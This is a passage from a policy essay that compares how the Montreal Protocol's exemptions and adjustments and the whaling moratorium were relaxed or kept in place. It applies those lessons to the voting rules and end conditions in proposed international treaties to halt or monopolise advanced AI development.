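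The court first dismissed the case because it thought the harm to NRDC's members was trivial, but it changed its mind on rehearing. The EPA's expert had estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of about 1 in 129,000, and the industry's expert had estimated 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four of them to develop skin cancer because of the rule, which gave it the right to sue.

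NRDC still lost. The judges held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. They reasoned that the treaty's clause on critical uses is only an "agreement to agree" and contains no conditions for exemptions, so the later decisions filled a gap instead of clarifying a term. The parties had also met after the EPA issued its rule and had not started the non-compliance procedure against the United States, which the judges took as a sign that governments meant to enforce such decisions through negotiation.

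The court was also worried about the Constitution. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. To avoid this problem, the judges read the Clean Air Act and the Protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment".

### Whether the ruling reaches adjustments

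The holding does not cover adjustments, because NRDC and the EPA agreed that the decisions in dispute were not adjustments. Two differences between adjustments and those decisions would also help someone trying to enforce an adjustment. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", and Article 2(9) of the Protocol states that adjustments are binding, while the clause on critical uses does not say whether later decisions are binding.

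The constitutional argument could still apply to adjustments, perhaps with more force. A law that automatically adopts every future adjustment gives an international meeting more influence over American law than one that lets the meeting settle the details of an exemption. But the court's constitutional remarks did not decide the case, and *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), a case note on the ruling, classes them as dicta, meaning comments that do not bind later courts. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited". Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on an international law blog, asked whether the parties' decisions were really only political commitments.

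Congress can also limit the effect of future adjustments. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties had later adopted an earlier deadline, that provision would not have required the EPA to follow it. The United States would then have had an obligation to other governments to phase out methyl bromide faster than its own law required.

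The same gap could arise after a vote to end an AI monopoly. Suppose each member had passed a law banning large training runs outside the consortium. The vote would end governments' duty to keep those bans, but the bans would stay in force until legislatures repealed them, unless the laws were written to lapse after such a vote. In the United States, a law that lapsed automatically might face the constitutional objection that the D.C. Circuit raised.

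### The United States and the Protocol in 2026

In January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, 2026). They included the UN climate convention, which no country had left before. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty (AP, *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026). The complaint about sovereignty would apply especially strongly to a treaty that lets other countries impose a limit by vote.

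The United States nevertheless appears to have remained in the ozone treaty. In November 2026, allAfrica reported that the Protocol still had 198 parties, and the United States was not among the 22 that had yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment. The count does not show whether the administration intends to stay, because withdrawal takes a year and a notice sent during 2026 would not yet have changed it.

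Leaving might also be legally difficult. Freedman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a president alone can withdraw the United States from the climate convention, because the Senate approved that treaty. The Senate also approved the Montreal Protocol, in 1988, and Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act. Withdrawal would not repeal that act, so American companies would still face domestic limits. They would also lose much of their foreign trade in the controlled chemicals unless the remaining parties found that the United States was still complying with the protocol.

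## What happens when experts and governments are asked to relax a control

Ending an AI monopoly would require governments to lift a limit, but nearly all the ozone adjustments tightened one, so they are a poor guide to how governments would handle that decision. The ozone parties have relaxed controls in two ways, through yearly exemptions for methyl bromide and through a small adjustment on HCFCs in 2018. A third case comes from the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for whales. Its member governments kept the ban on commercial whaling even after its scientists devised a method for reopening the industry safely.

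### The test for a critical use

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests, weeds and fungi in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997, the parties set the test for exempting such uses as "critical" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use qualifies only if the government nominating it determines that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption". The user must also lack a technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local circumstances.

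The same decision requires a government to reduce need and use existing stocks before it allows new production, conditions that NRDC later accused the EPA of breaking. The government must also show that it is trying to develop alternatives and get them approved.

TEAP reviews whether alternatives exist and whether the conditions on production are met. The decision does not ask TEAP to review the claim of market disruption, so each government judges that itself.

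PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, had opposed including economic feasibility in the test because it expected this to increase use of the chemical. It later blamed the economic criterion for the large exemptions of 2005. But a purely technical test would have required farmers to adopt any alternative that worked, whatever it cost.

Governments also have a quicker route for emergencies. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a government use up to 20 tonnes once it notifies the secretariat. The experts apply the critical-use criteria afterwards, and the next Meeting of the Parties reviews the case.

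### How a nomination becomes an exemption

TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) sets out the steps, and Canada's request for 2025 illustrates them. In early 2024 Canada nominated 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The secretariat passed the nomination to TEAP's methyl bromide committee, which sent Canada questions and then met in March. The committee can recommend all, part or none of the amount, or declare itself "unable to assess" a nomination and ask for more information. It recommended the full amount, which the parties approved in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

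The committee uses standard assumptions, such as how much fumigant a field needs, and must get the parties' approval before changing them. It counts an alternative as technically feasible if farmers using it can control pests well enough to keep growing the crop to existing market standards. When a government applies again for the same use, the committee starts from the amount the parties last approved, so a generous political decision in one year can influence the technical review in the next.

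A government's own rules can also affect the evidence that experts assess. The main chemical alternatives had worked for strawberry nurseries in other countries, but Prince Edward Island did not allow them because of concerns about groundwater, though it did allow mixtures containing methyl bromide. The committee accepted that the nursery had no feasible alternative but urged Canada to reconsider the other fumigants. A member government of an AI treaty might also be able to create the conditions it then asked experts to assess.

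### What governments requested and approved

TEAP's running totals show the amounts governments requested and the amounts the parties approved, but not the committee's recommendations. The table shows selected years for developed countries, in tonnes.

| Year of use | Requested | Approved | Share approved | Requested by the United States | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
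| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 86% | 9,386 | 8,082 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% | 6,415 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% | 2,388 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% | 442 | 442 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The parties approved at least four-fifths of the total requested in every year shown. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* reports that they had approved about 90 per cent of what the United States had requested since the programme began.

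There is evidence that governments approved more methyl bromide for 2008 than their experts advised. Beyond Pesticides' *Montreal Protocol Nations Grant U.S. Methyl Bromide Uses Despite Ban* (2006) reports that the parties granted the United States 5,900 of the 7,100 tons it requested, although the technical committee had recommended a larger cut. Beyond Pesticides is a campaign group and does not give the committee's figure, but its other two numbers match TEAP's once converted from American short tons. A high approval rate alone does not show that governments ignored their experts, who may have recommended most of what applicants wanted.

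Reported use also suggests that the early exemptions were too large. Six countries and the European Union reported using about 11,540 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, 72 per cent of what the parties had approved for them. The European Union used 2,530 of its 4,393 tonnes, and the United States used 7,170 of its 9,553. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, the stockpile in dispute in NRDC's lawsuit.

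TEAP gives some reasons for not simply subtracting stocks from an exemption. Private companies own the stocks, may hold them for other customers or for uses the treaty does not restrict, and need to keep some for emergencies. But these reasons cannot explain why the European Union, which had only 216 tonnes in stock at the start of 2005, left more than 40 per cent of its exemption unused.

### The dispute over the methyl bromide committee

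The experts began reviewing nominations in 2003, and the disagreement soon extended to how the committee worked. The committee's October 2003 report had marked some nominations only as "noted". Governments wanted a clearer answer, so they asked the committee to sort these nominations into those it recommended, those it did not recommend, and those it could not assess (TEAP, 2004). TEAP endorsed the results in February 2004.

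The parties failed to agree on the exemptions in November 2003 and met again in Montreal in March 2004. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2004), they compromised by setting separate limits for use and production, so farmers could fumigate with old stock while companies made less new gas. The parties also created a working group to review the committee's procedures and terms of reference.

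In a background note for the working group, the Ozone Secretariat counted 27 committee members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones. Only developed countries had reached their phase-out date, so most reviewers came from the group of countries whose requests they were reviewing. The Secretariat asked the working group to consider how to improve the balance.

The United States made a different complaint, arguing in its nomination that the test required reviewers to judge an alternative from the user's standpoint, taking account of local pests and climate. It wanted them to understand how American farming differed from farming elsewhere. When governments later returned some American requests for 2006 to the committee, the United States supplied more information. The U.S. government's *United States Request for Reconsideration for 2006* (2005) included a request for 61.5 tonnes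 to fumigate cocoa beans.

This argument was reasonable, because a fumigant that works in one soil may fail in another. But it made requests harder to refuse, since the applicant usually knew the local conditions better than the committee did. Experts assessing a single AI consortium would depend even more on information from the consortium itself.

In *Decision Ex.I/4* (Ozone Secretariat), adopted in March 2004, governments recognised that feasible alternatives existed for most uses of methyl bromide, but that these were not always feasible in the circumstances of a particular exemption request. They also told countries with exemptions to submit plans by February 2006 for ending their critical uses.

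The review led to new rules requiring the committee to explain what information was missing when it could not assess a nomination. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the reforms also calls for a transparent exchange of information with applicants and urges strict application of TEAP's terms of reference to the committee's membership.

These reforms made the committee's reasoning easier to check, but they also gave governments more say over how it worked. Governments could openly influence the process by sending requests back, controlling the standard assumptions and approving a different amount, but none of this shows that a government told an expert what to conclude. Governments disagreed so much that they needed three meetings to settle the exemptions for 2006, including a second extraordinary meeting.

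The parties nevertheless agreed to the larger exemptions. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) describes their 2007 decision on exemptions for 2009 as reached by consensus. Governments that objected to the size of the American request could have withheld consensus, and without a decision the limit would have stayed at zero. They accepted a compromise, probably because they had other business with the United States and expected the amounts to fall.

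### Why the exemptions nearly disappeared

The exempted amounts fell from 16,050 tonnes for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes for 2025. The European Union received its last exemption for 2008, Japan for 2013 and the United States for 2016. Four developing countries also received exemptions after their own 2015 deadline, but the last of these, 19 tonnes for South Africa, was for 2023.

Most of the decline came from smaller requests, since the parties continued to approve most of what governments asked for. The rules encouraged governments to ask for less. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1* describes exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" from the phase-out. Each one expired, so a government had to make its case again and show that it was looking for alternatives. Farmers could not count on renewal, which gave them a reason to try other methods.

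TEAP warns against treating the whole decline as progress. Some farmers may have used old stocks instead of switching to alternatives, and the panel thinks about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks may remain. The totals also leave out methyl bromide for quarantine treatment of traded goods, a use the treaty does not limit.

Only Canada made a request for 2025, and it aimed to stop applying by 2026. Its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting in June 2025, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). None of the volumes on TEAP's list for 2026 is devoted to critical-use nominations.

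The exemptions therefore relaxed the control too much at first but did not undo the phase-out. An AI treaty could use this design to let named developers outside the consortium do specified work for a year at a time, with a new review before each renewal. The comparison is limited because an unused methyl bromide allowance expires at the end of the year, while a company keeps what it learned from training an advanced model and may keep the model too.

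### The 2018 adjustment on HCFCs

The 2018 adjustment widened the permitted uses of HCFCs. Before it, developed countries could use their 0.5 per cent allowance for 2020–2030 only to service refrigerators and air conditioners that existed on 1 January 2020.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* adds three uses: servicing existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. It makes the same additions to the later allowance for developing countries.

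The change did not increase the allowance. A country with a baseline of 10,000 ODP tonnes could consume 50 ODP tonnes a year both before and after it, but could now use some of that for rockets or treating burns. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) describes the outcome as allowing countries to exceed the limits by 0.5 per cent, which could suggest that the figure was new.

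The adjustment also added a clause that could matter more in future. It lets the parties permit, with no numerical limit, any further production or consumption necessary for uses they agree are essential. The clause raised nobody's allowance in 2018, but a later meeting can use it to do so by ordinary decision.

In an earlier decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, governments had asked TEAP to estimate developed countries' HCFC needs between 2020 and 2030 for fire suppression, solvents and other niche uses, and to examine the alternatives. The Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, which adopted the adjustment, cites TEAP's 2018 report as finding a continuing need for HCFCs in fire protection and "some other niche applications".

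Bargaining also helped shape the final list. The United States had submitted one proposal, and Australia and Canada another. At the meeting, Russia asked to include rocket solvents and medical sprays. Nigeria warned that such exemptions might "open a floodgate" of further requests, and Switzerland questioned whether an allowance for servicing was the right way to handle these uses.

Some developing countries then asked for more time to use HCFCs for cooling in very hot climates. Others called this a "blank check", and the parties agreed only to examine the question. Nigeria's warning was therefore partly right, though the parties kept the additions small.

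This case removes most of the doubt about whether governments can use an adjustment to loosen a control. The parties adopted the change expressly under Article 2(9), and the United Nations notified every party of it on that basis. The precedent is narrow, because they widened the permitted uses without raising the percentage. They also knew roughly how much they were permitting, since the existing cap still applied to the listed uses. Ending an AI monopoly would have no such cap unless the treaty's drafters included one.

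### The whaling moratorium and its review

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. It did so by changing the Schedule, the part of the whaling convention that contains the binding rules. The change included a promise to keep the ban under review on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, the Commission was to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

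Changing the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting yes or no. The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than it needed. Lifting it would require the same majority, so governments with just over a quarter of the votes could keep it in place for as long as they wished.

According to the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998* (1998), the Commission recognised in 1992 that its old system of setting catch limits, which sorted whale stocks into classes, had several faults. Its Scientific Committee developed a replacement called the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a population's catch limit from past catches and survey estimates of its size. Uncertain estimates produce a lower limit. The scientists tested the formula in computer simulations to check that it would protect whales even if some of the data or assumptions were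 wrong.

The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reports that hunters could take no whales from a population below 54 per cent of its size before hunting began, and that the catch limits would let populations grow to more than 70 per cent of that size.

The committee of about 100 scientists backed the procedure unanimously, but governments declined to adopt it at the Commission's meeting in Kyoto in May 1993. The committee's chair, the British marine biologist Philip Hammond, resigned the post in protest but remained a member. He called the governments' reasons political and complained that they had treated the committee's "unanimous recommendations on a matter of primary importance" with contempt.

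The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure the following year but did not resume catch limits. Its *Annual Report 1999* (1999) explains that the Commission first wanted to complete other work, including a system of inspectors and observers. Governments worked on the combined package, called the Revised Management Scheme, from 1994 until they reached deadlock in 2006.

Some whaling countries had other ways to keep whaling. Under the convention, a government that objects to a Schedule change in time does not have to follow it. Norway had made a valid objection, so the moratorium did not bind it when it allowed its whalers to take 296 minke whales in 1993, though The Independent described this as "defying" the Commission. Japan had also objected, but it withdrew its objection under American pressure and became bound by the moratorium. It continued to catch whales under permits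 for scientific research.

In 2018 Japan proposed resuming commercial catches from abundant stocks and making it easier to change the Schedule. The Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan then withdrew, effective 30 June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

### Whether politics overrode the science

Hammond's resignation supports the view that governments ignored advice they had asked for. They had promised to review the whaling ban based on scientific advice, waited years for a safe method and then refused to adopt it when the scientists agreed on one. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* says that the United Kingdom opposes all whaling apart from limited hunting by indigenous communities. No finding about the number of whales could change that position, so a government that held it could support the scientific review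 while intending to vote against whaling whatever the result.

The other reading is that the scientists had answered only part of the question. Their procedure calculated how many whales hunters could take without depleting a population, but it did not settle whether hunters could kill whales humanely or whether anyone could keep them to their quotas. Hammond accepted that the Commission still had to debate both points and emphasised that adopting the procedure would not by itself end the moratorium.

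The concern about inspection was well founded. In the 1990s Russian scientists disclosed that Soviet whaling fleets had concealed large illegal catches for decades. A formula that depends on catch records is less reliable if governments falsify them, and catch limits don't protect whales if whalers ignore them.

Some critics also questioned the science. A letter in The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, replied to Hammond that the committee's simulations had not yet convinced anyone outside it. The letter also asked whether he expected a minority of pro-whaling governments to dominate the Commission.

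Morishita and Goodman argue in *Role and Problems of the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission* that the committee reflected the Commission's political divisions and failed to give consensus advice on important issues. One worked for Japan's fisheries agency and the other for the institute that ran Japan's research whaling, so they had a stake in the dispute. Still, their account suggests that the unanimous support for the procedure was unusual and that governments could not have expected equally clear answers to every later question.

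Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different decisions. The Commission had good reasons to keep catches at zero in 1993, since it had no reliable inspection system. It had much weaker reasons to refuse the procedure, because adopting it would not have permitted any catches. By 2006, after twelve years of talks, unfinished technical work no longer convincingly explained the delay. Many governments simply opposed whaling, which they were entitled to do, but the original promise of a scientific review had given whaling countries reason to expect something else.

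### Relaxing too much and keeping a ban too long

The methyl bromide and whaling cases went wrong in opposite directions. Governments approved more methyl bromide than farmers used, and in at least one year apparently more than their experts recommended. On whaling, governments kept the ban even after scientists had produced the method they were asked for. The strict rule was the default in both cases, so the default alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

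The governments' interests explain more of the difference between the two outcomes. The other countries needed the one that wanted the most methyl bromide, and each exemption lasted only a year. Few governments gained from whaling, and many opponents of whaling objected to it on principle and had little interest in a compromise. The three-quarters rule made the ban harder to lift, but Japan's proposal failed to win even a simple majority in the 2018 vote.

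Making an expert finding mandatory would address only the first problem. If the parties could approve no more methyl bromide than the committee recommended, they could not have increased the amount in a political bargain. The same rule would not have reopened whaling, because the scientists had already given their approval and governments still had to vote. It would also have put more pressure on the methyl bromide experts, because their recommendations would have limited every government's request.

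An AI treaty could deal with the second problem by listing in advance every condition for ending the monopoly, including how governments would check compliance. It could also give the experts sole authority to declare the scientific conditions met. Governments would still vote on whether to act, but they could not claim, as the Commission in effect did in 1993, that the technical question remained open.

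Such a list would not persuade a government that wanted to keep AI development restricted for other reasons, such as the risk of war or the loss of jobs. If those reasons are to count, the drafters would need to state them as conditions from the start. Otherwise a member that joined because it expected the monopoly to end on scientific grounds might leave, as Japan did, and begin developing AI on its own.

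## What AI proposals say about ending restrictions or exclusivity

Writers who want to restrict advanced AI have described in detail how inspectors could count chips and check training runs. Most have written far less about how the restrictions would end.

Some proposals, such as MAGIC, would create a monopoly by letting one international body develop advanced AI and barring everyone else. Others would halt development by everyone. If AI were later found to be safe enough, development could resume under a halt proposal, perhaps inside a single international project. Under a monopoly, the same finding might allow the international body to build more powerful systems while everyone else remained barred, and exclusivity would end only if other developers were allowed to resume work.

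### Five proposals compared

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper with two others, wrote two of the proposals in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper prepared for that year's AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, supports the MAGIC monopoly. His draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban all training above a computing threshold.

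Two more proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Later that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt, published a closely related text as an appendix to a report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

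The fifth proposal deals mainly with the end of an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit on training and asks when governments should raise it.

| Proposal | Restriction | Who decides to relax it | Finding required | Vote | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, policy paper | Monopoly | World leaders and AI experts | Development would be safe and beneficial | Not stated | Not stated |
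| Miotti, draft treaty | Halt | A future agency | "Compelling evidence" that it can build safely | Not stated | Limit stays |
| If Anyone Builds It | Halt | Technical secretariat and 15-member council | None on safety | Majority for a new limit, no objections for an amendment | Limit stays |
| Scher and colleagues | Halt | Technical body, United States and China | None on safety | Either country can block | Limit stays |
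| Finke | Limit on training | Signatories, advised by a new organisation | Conditions that governments agree later | Not stated | Agreement ends |

### Permission for the consortium or for everyone

In *Taking control*, Miotti writes that innovation could occur "once world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it would be safe and beneficial, so both groups would have to agree. But in a later passage, the experts are the consortium's own researchers, and the permission is for them to build powerful systems. Their finding would let the consortium do more but would not end its exclusivity.

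Miotti does not specify how world leaders would vote, or what would happen if they disagreed with the researchers. He also has the consortium set and update the computing threshold, so the monopolist would decide how much of the field to reserve for itself.

Under the paper's proposal, companies working somewhat below the threshold would have to prove to a regulator that their systems were safe, and the regulator would not have to prove them dangerous. If governments applied the same burden of proof to outside developers, the monopoly would last until an outsider proved that its plans were safe. A company that could not build advanced systems would have trouble producing that proof.

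Miotti's draft treaty would let an international agency lift the moratorium if the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would judge the evidence itself and could act on its finding without separate approval from governments.

The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, because the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create one. Until then, they would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the computing threshold, though the treaty states no voting rule for these meetings. The agency's power to lift the moratorium covers only this threshold. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, which would remain illegal even if the agency removed the limit on computing power.

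The treaty has no amendment procedure for fixing this, so under the general law of treaties, an amendment would normally bind only the governments that accepted it.

### A council of fifteen

The If Anyone Builds It draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same threshold the MAGIC paper suggests. Developers had exceeded that figure by August 2025, so governments would probably face requests from the start to raise it.

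An international agency would run the treaty through a conference of all member states, an executive council and a technical secretariat led by a director-general. The council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have fixed seats, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms.

The secretariat would propose changes to the training limit, and the council would try to agree on them by consensus. If the council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting could adopt the changes. The Montreal Protocol sets no deadline for reaching consensus.

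If all 15 council members voted, eight could change the limit for the whole world. The quorum is only ten, so six votes could be enough. No member has a veto, so a change could pass even if the United States and China both voted against it. Most countries would have no vote, whereas every party to the Montreal Protocol can vote on an adjustment.

This draft comes closer to a two-key procedure than the ozone treaty. Any party to the ozone treaty can propose an adjustment, and the assessment panels cannot stop it. Under the draft, only the secretariat can propose a new training limit, so the council could not raise the limit against its experts' advice. But the council also appoints the director-general and can dismiss one by a two-thirds vote. Ten governments could therefore replace a director-general who refused to propose the change they wanted.

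The director-general could change the limit alone if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power is clearly meant for tightening the limit, so if the council could not reach a majority, the old, looser limit would return even if the danger had not passed.

A vote after one day suits an emergency but is a poor way to relax a limit, because governments cannot take back what developers learn from a large training run. An AI treaty could keep the quick vote for tightening limits and require several months' notice before any vote to loosen them, as the ozone treaty does for all adjustments.

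The council could also allow exceptions for particular activities, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. An exception could permit training above the general limit, under the agency's supervision. Each exception would need two-thirds of the council, or ten votes, and the director-general would have to consider the activity safe. These voting rules are backwards, because allowing one medical system would take more votes than raising the limit for everyone.

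### Where a higher limit becomes a new treaty

Changing the purposes or voting rules of the If Anyone Builds It draft would require an amendment. A third of the parties would have to support considering the amendment, and a single objection would defeat it. If the council recommended the amendment, it would pass unless a government rejected it within 90 days.

The drafters explain that they made the treaty hard to amend so that governments could not relax thresholds under short-term pressure. But the treaty's text lets a majority change the thresholds, so the strict amendment rule does not protect them.

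A large enough increase in the limit would amount to ending the halt. The council could not openly authorise superintelligence this way, because the treaty's first article would still forbid it, but it could probably raise the limit tenfold as a technical change. An increase so large that the limit no longer served the treaty's purpose would need everyone's consent, but the draft does not specify how large that is. If a government complained, the council would probably rule on its own decision under the dispute procedure.

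The Montreal Protocol has a clearer boundary because the parties can check whether a chemical is listed. An AI treaty could copy this by setting a maximum that the parties could adopt by vote and requiring an amendment to exceed it.

The draft would allow a country, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities used to develop superintelligence. One article would require the country to stop "without delay" once the agency certified that the work had ceased. This expert finding would take effect automatically, without a vote. An automatic rule is easier to accept here than it would be for a judgement about whether future AI was safe, because inspectors can check whether a data centre has shut down.

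### A council of two

The version by Scher and colleagues replaces the 15-member council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. A technical body could still change definitions and training limits, but either country could veto its decisions. As before, an emergency change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either country could undo an urgent tightening by withholding its consent.

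The two countries could also amend the agreement by consensus, without an expert finding. Other governments could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The two countries together could thus end the halt worldwide, and either one alone could keep it in place. Under the book's draft, by contrast, eight council members could raise the limit over both countries' objections, and any party could block an amendment.

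Scher and colleagues argue that limiting the number of countries that must consent keeps the agreement flexible. They also think no agreement could work without both the United States and China. That is a good reason to give both a veto, but a weaker reason to deny other countries a vote. Without one, a country such as India or France would have to accept the superpowers' judgement about a danger that threatened its population.

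The proposal acknowledges that other powerful states would join only if the agreement suited their interests, and it leaves room for more council members. Each new member would have a veto, so a larger council would make the halt harder both to tighten and to end.

The two drafts also treat smaller training runs differently. Both require developers to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. In the earlier draft, a run could go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days, although the agency could extend its review without limit. In the later draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site.

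### Conditions for lifting a restriction

Neither draft lists the conditions under which AI development could resume. The If Anyone Builds It treaty deliberately omits a plan for this, on the grounds that agreeing on how AI should eventually continue would be another difficult step, and that governments could stop the race without taking it.

The argument is reasonable if the danger is urgent, but it leaves a later meeting without a standard for deciding whether to end the restrictions. The whaling moratorium provided for a review, based on scientific advice, by a set date. The AI draft has unlimited duration and provides only for a general review conference every three years.

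In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Scher and colleagues. Both conditions would have to be met, and the second depends on the public rather than on governments. The quoted text does not specify who would measure either one. A referendum, an opinion poll and a vote by elected governments could each be treated as evidence of public support, and they might give different answers.

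Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a practical form of such a ban. They suggest that governments might lift it after the following developments:

- Researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
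- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

Governments might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power or relations between states. The conditions do not include public support. They are not part of the agreement's legal text, so the two council members could end the halt before any of them are met, or continue it after all of them are.

Under the last condition, a halt could turn into a monopoly. Finke assumes that if governments created a global project, the original restrictions would still apply to everyone else. Creating the project would then end the halt but begin a period of exclusivity, and governments would need another set of conditions to end that. Finke also points out that if the agreement required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the halt in force by staying out.

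### Finke's comparison of conditions

Finke uses "relaxation condition" for anything that triggers a higher limit and "termination condition" for anything that ends the agreement. Governments would probably relax the limit in steps, and a high enough limit would have the same effect as no agreement.

He judges each possible condition by four criteria. An accurate condition is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. He also considers how much freedom governments keep to change their minds, which he calls preservation of sovereignty, and whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

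| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
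| Conditions that governments specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are open to question. Finke gives a record without incidents a medium score for accuracy, although he doubts that safe use of today's systems shows that more powerful ones would be safe. Someone who wanted to prolong the restrictions could also cause an incident on purpose.

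Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In ranking them this way, Finke assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Only progress in preparing for AI, including safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, scores high on accuracy.

A council of experts could judge that progress, but Finke sees a problem with making its judgment binding on governments. Governments might care more than the experts about unemployment, for example, or be more cautious about the same risk. A state that expected to lose control of the decision might refuse to join. This is an argument for letting governments vote after the experts report, but it does not show what majority should be required.

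Finke surveys arms control agreements, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the ozone treaties. None of them sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its aim. He discusses the right to withdraw from the ozone treaties and treats the Vienna Convention as a precedent for settling details later. The convention's parties agreed to study the problem before restricting anything, whereas Finke would restrict AI at once and settle the conditions for relaxing the limit later.

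He does not discuss adjustments, which is a significant gap because he expects governments to relax AI limits by gradually raising a number in the treaty, the kind of change adjustments make.

### What happens if governments cannot agree

Finke recommends an initial agreement of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments had accepted no conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

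He gives no voting rule for these decisions. His main version seems to require every signatory to agree on the conditions, though he suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide instead. He assumes that the members of NATO and China would sign, for a total of 33 governments. If an extension also needed unanimous agreement, one government could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the agreement would end even if the other 32 still thought AI was too dangerous.

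This default conflicts with Finke's priorities. He ranks accuracy first, but an agreement that expires because of a deadlock would end without evidence that the risks had fallen. An automatic extension while the new organisation finished its work would fit his criteria better, although it would leave governments less free to change course.

In the other halt proposals, the existing limit would stay in place if nobody acted, but it would constrain AI ability less as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could do with 10^22 operations what had taken 10^24. Runs of 10^22 operations would be at the bottom of the range that needs approval. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better methods to slow this trend, and their technical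 body could lower the limits.

Under a monopoly with a fixed threshold, the same trend would gradually weaken exclusivity without a certificate or a vote. A default meant to preserve the monopoly would therefore have to lower the threshold regularly, rather than leave the old number in place as an ozone-style rule would.

Another approach sets the end date in advance. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that restraint under such an agreement lasts only while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead.

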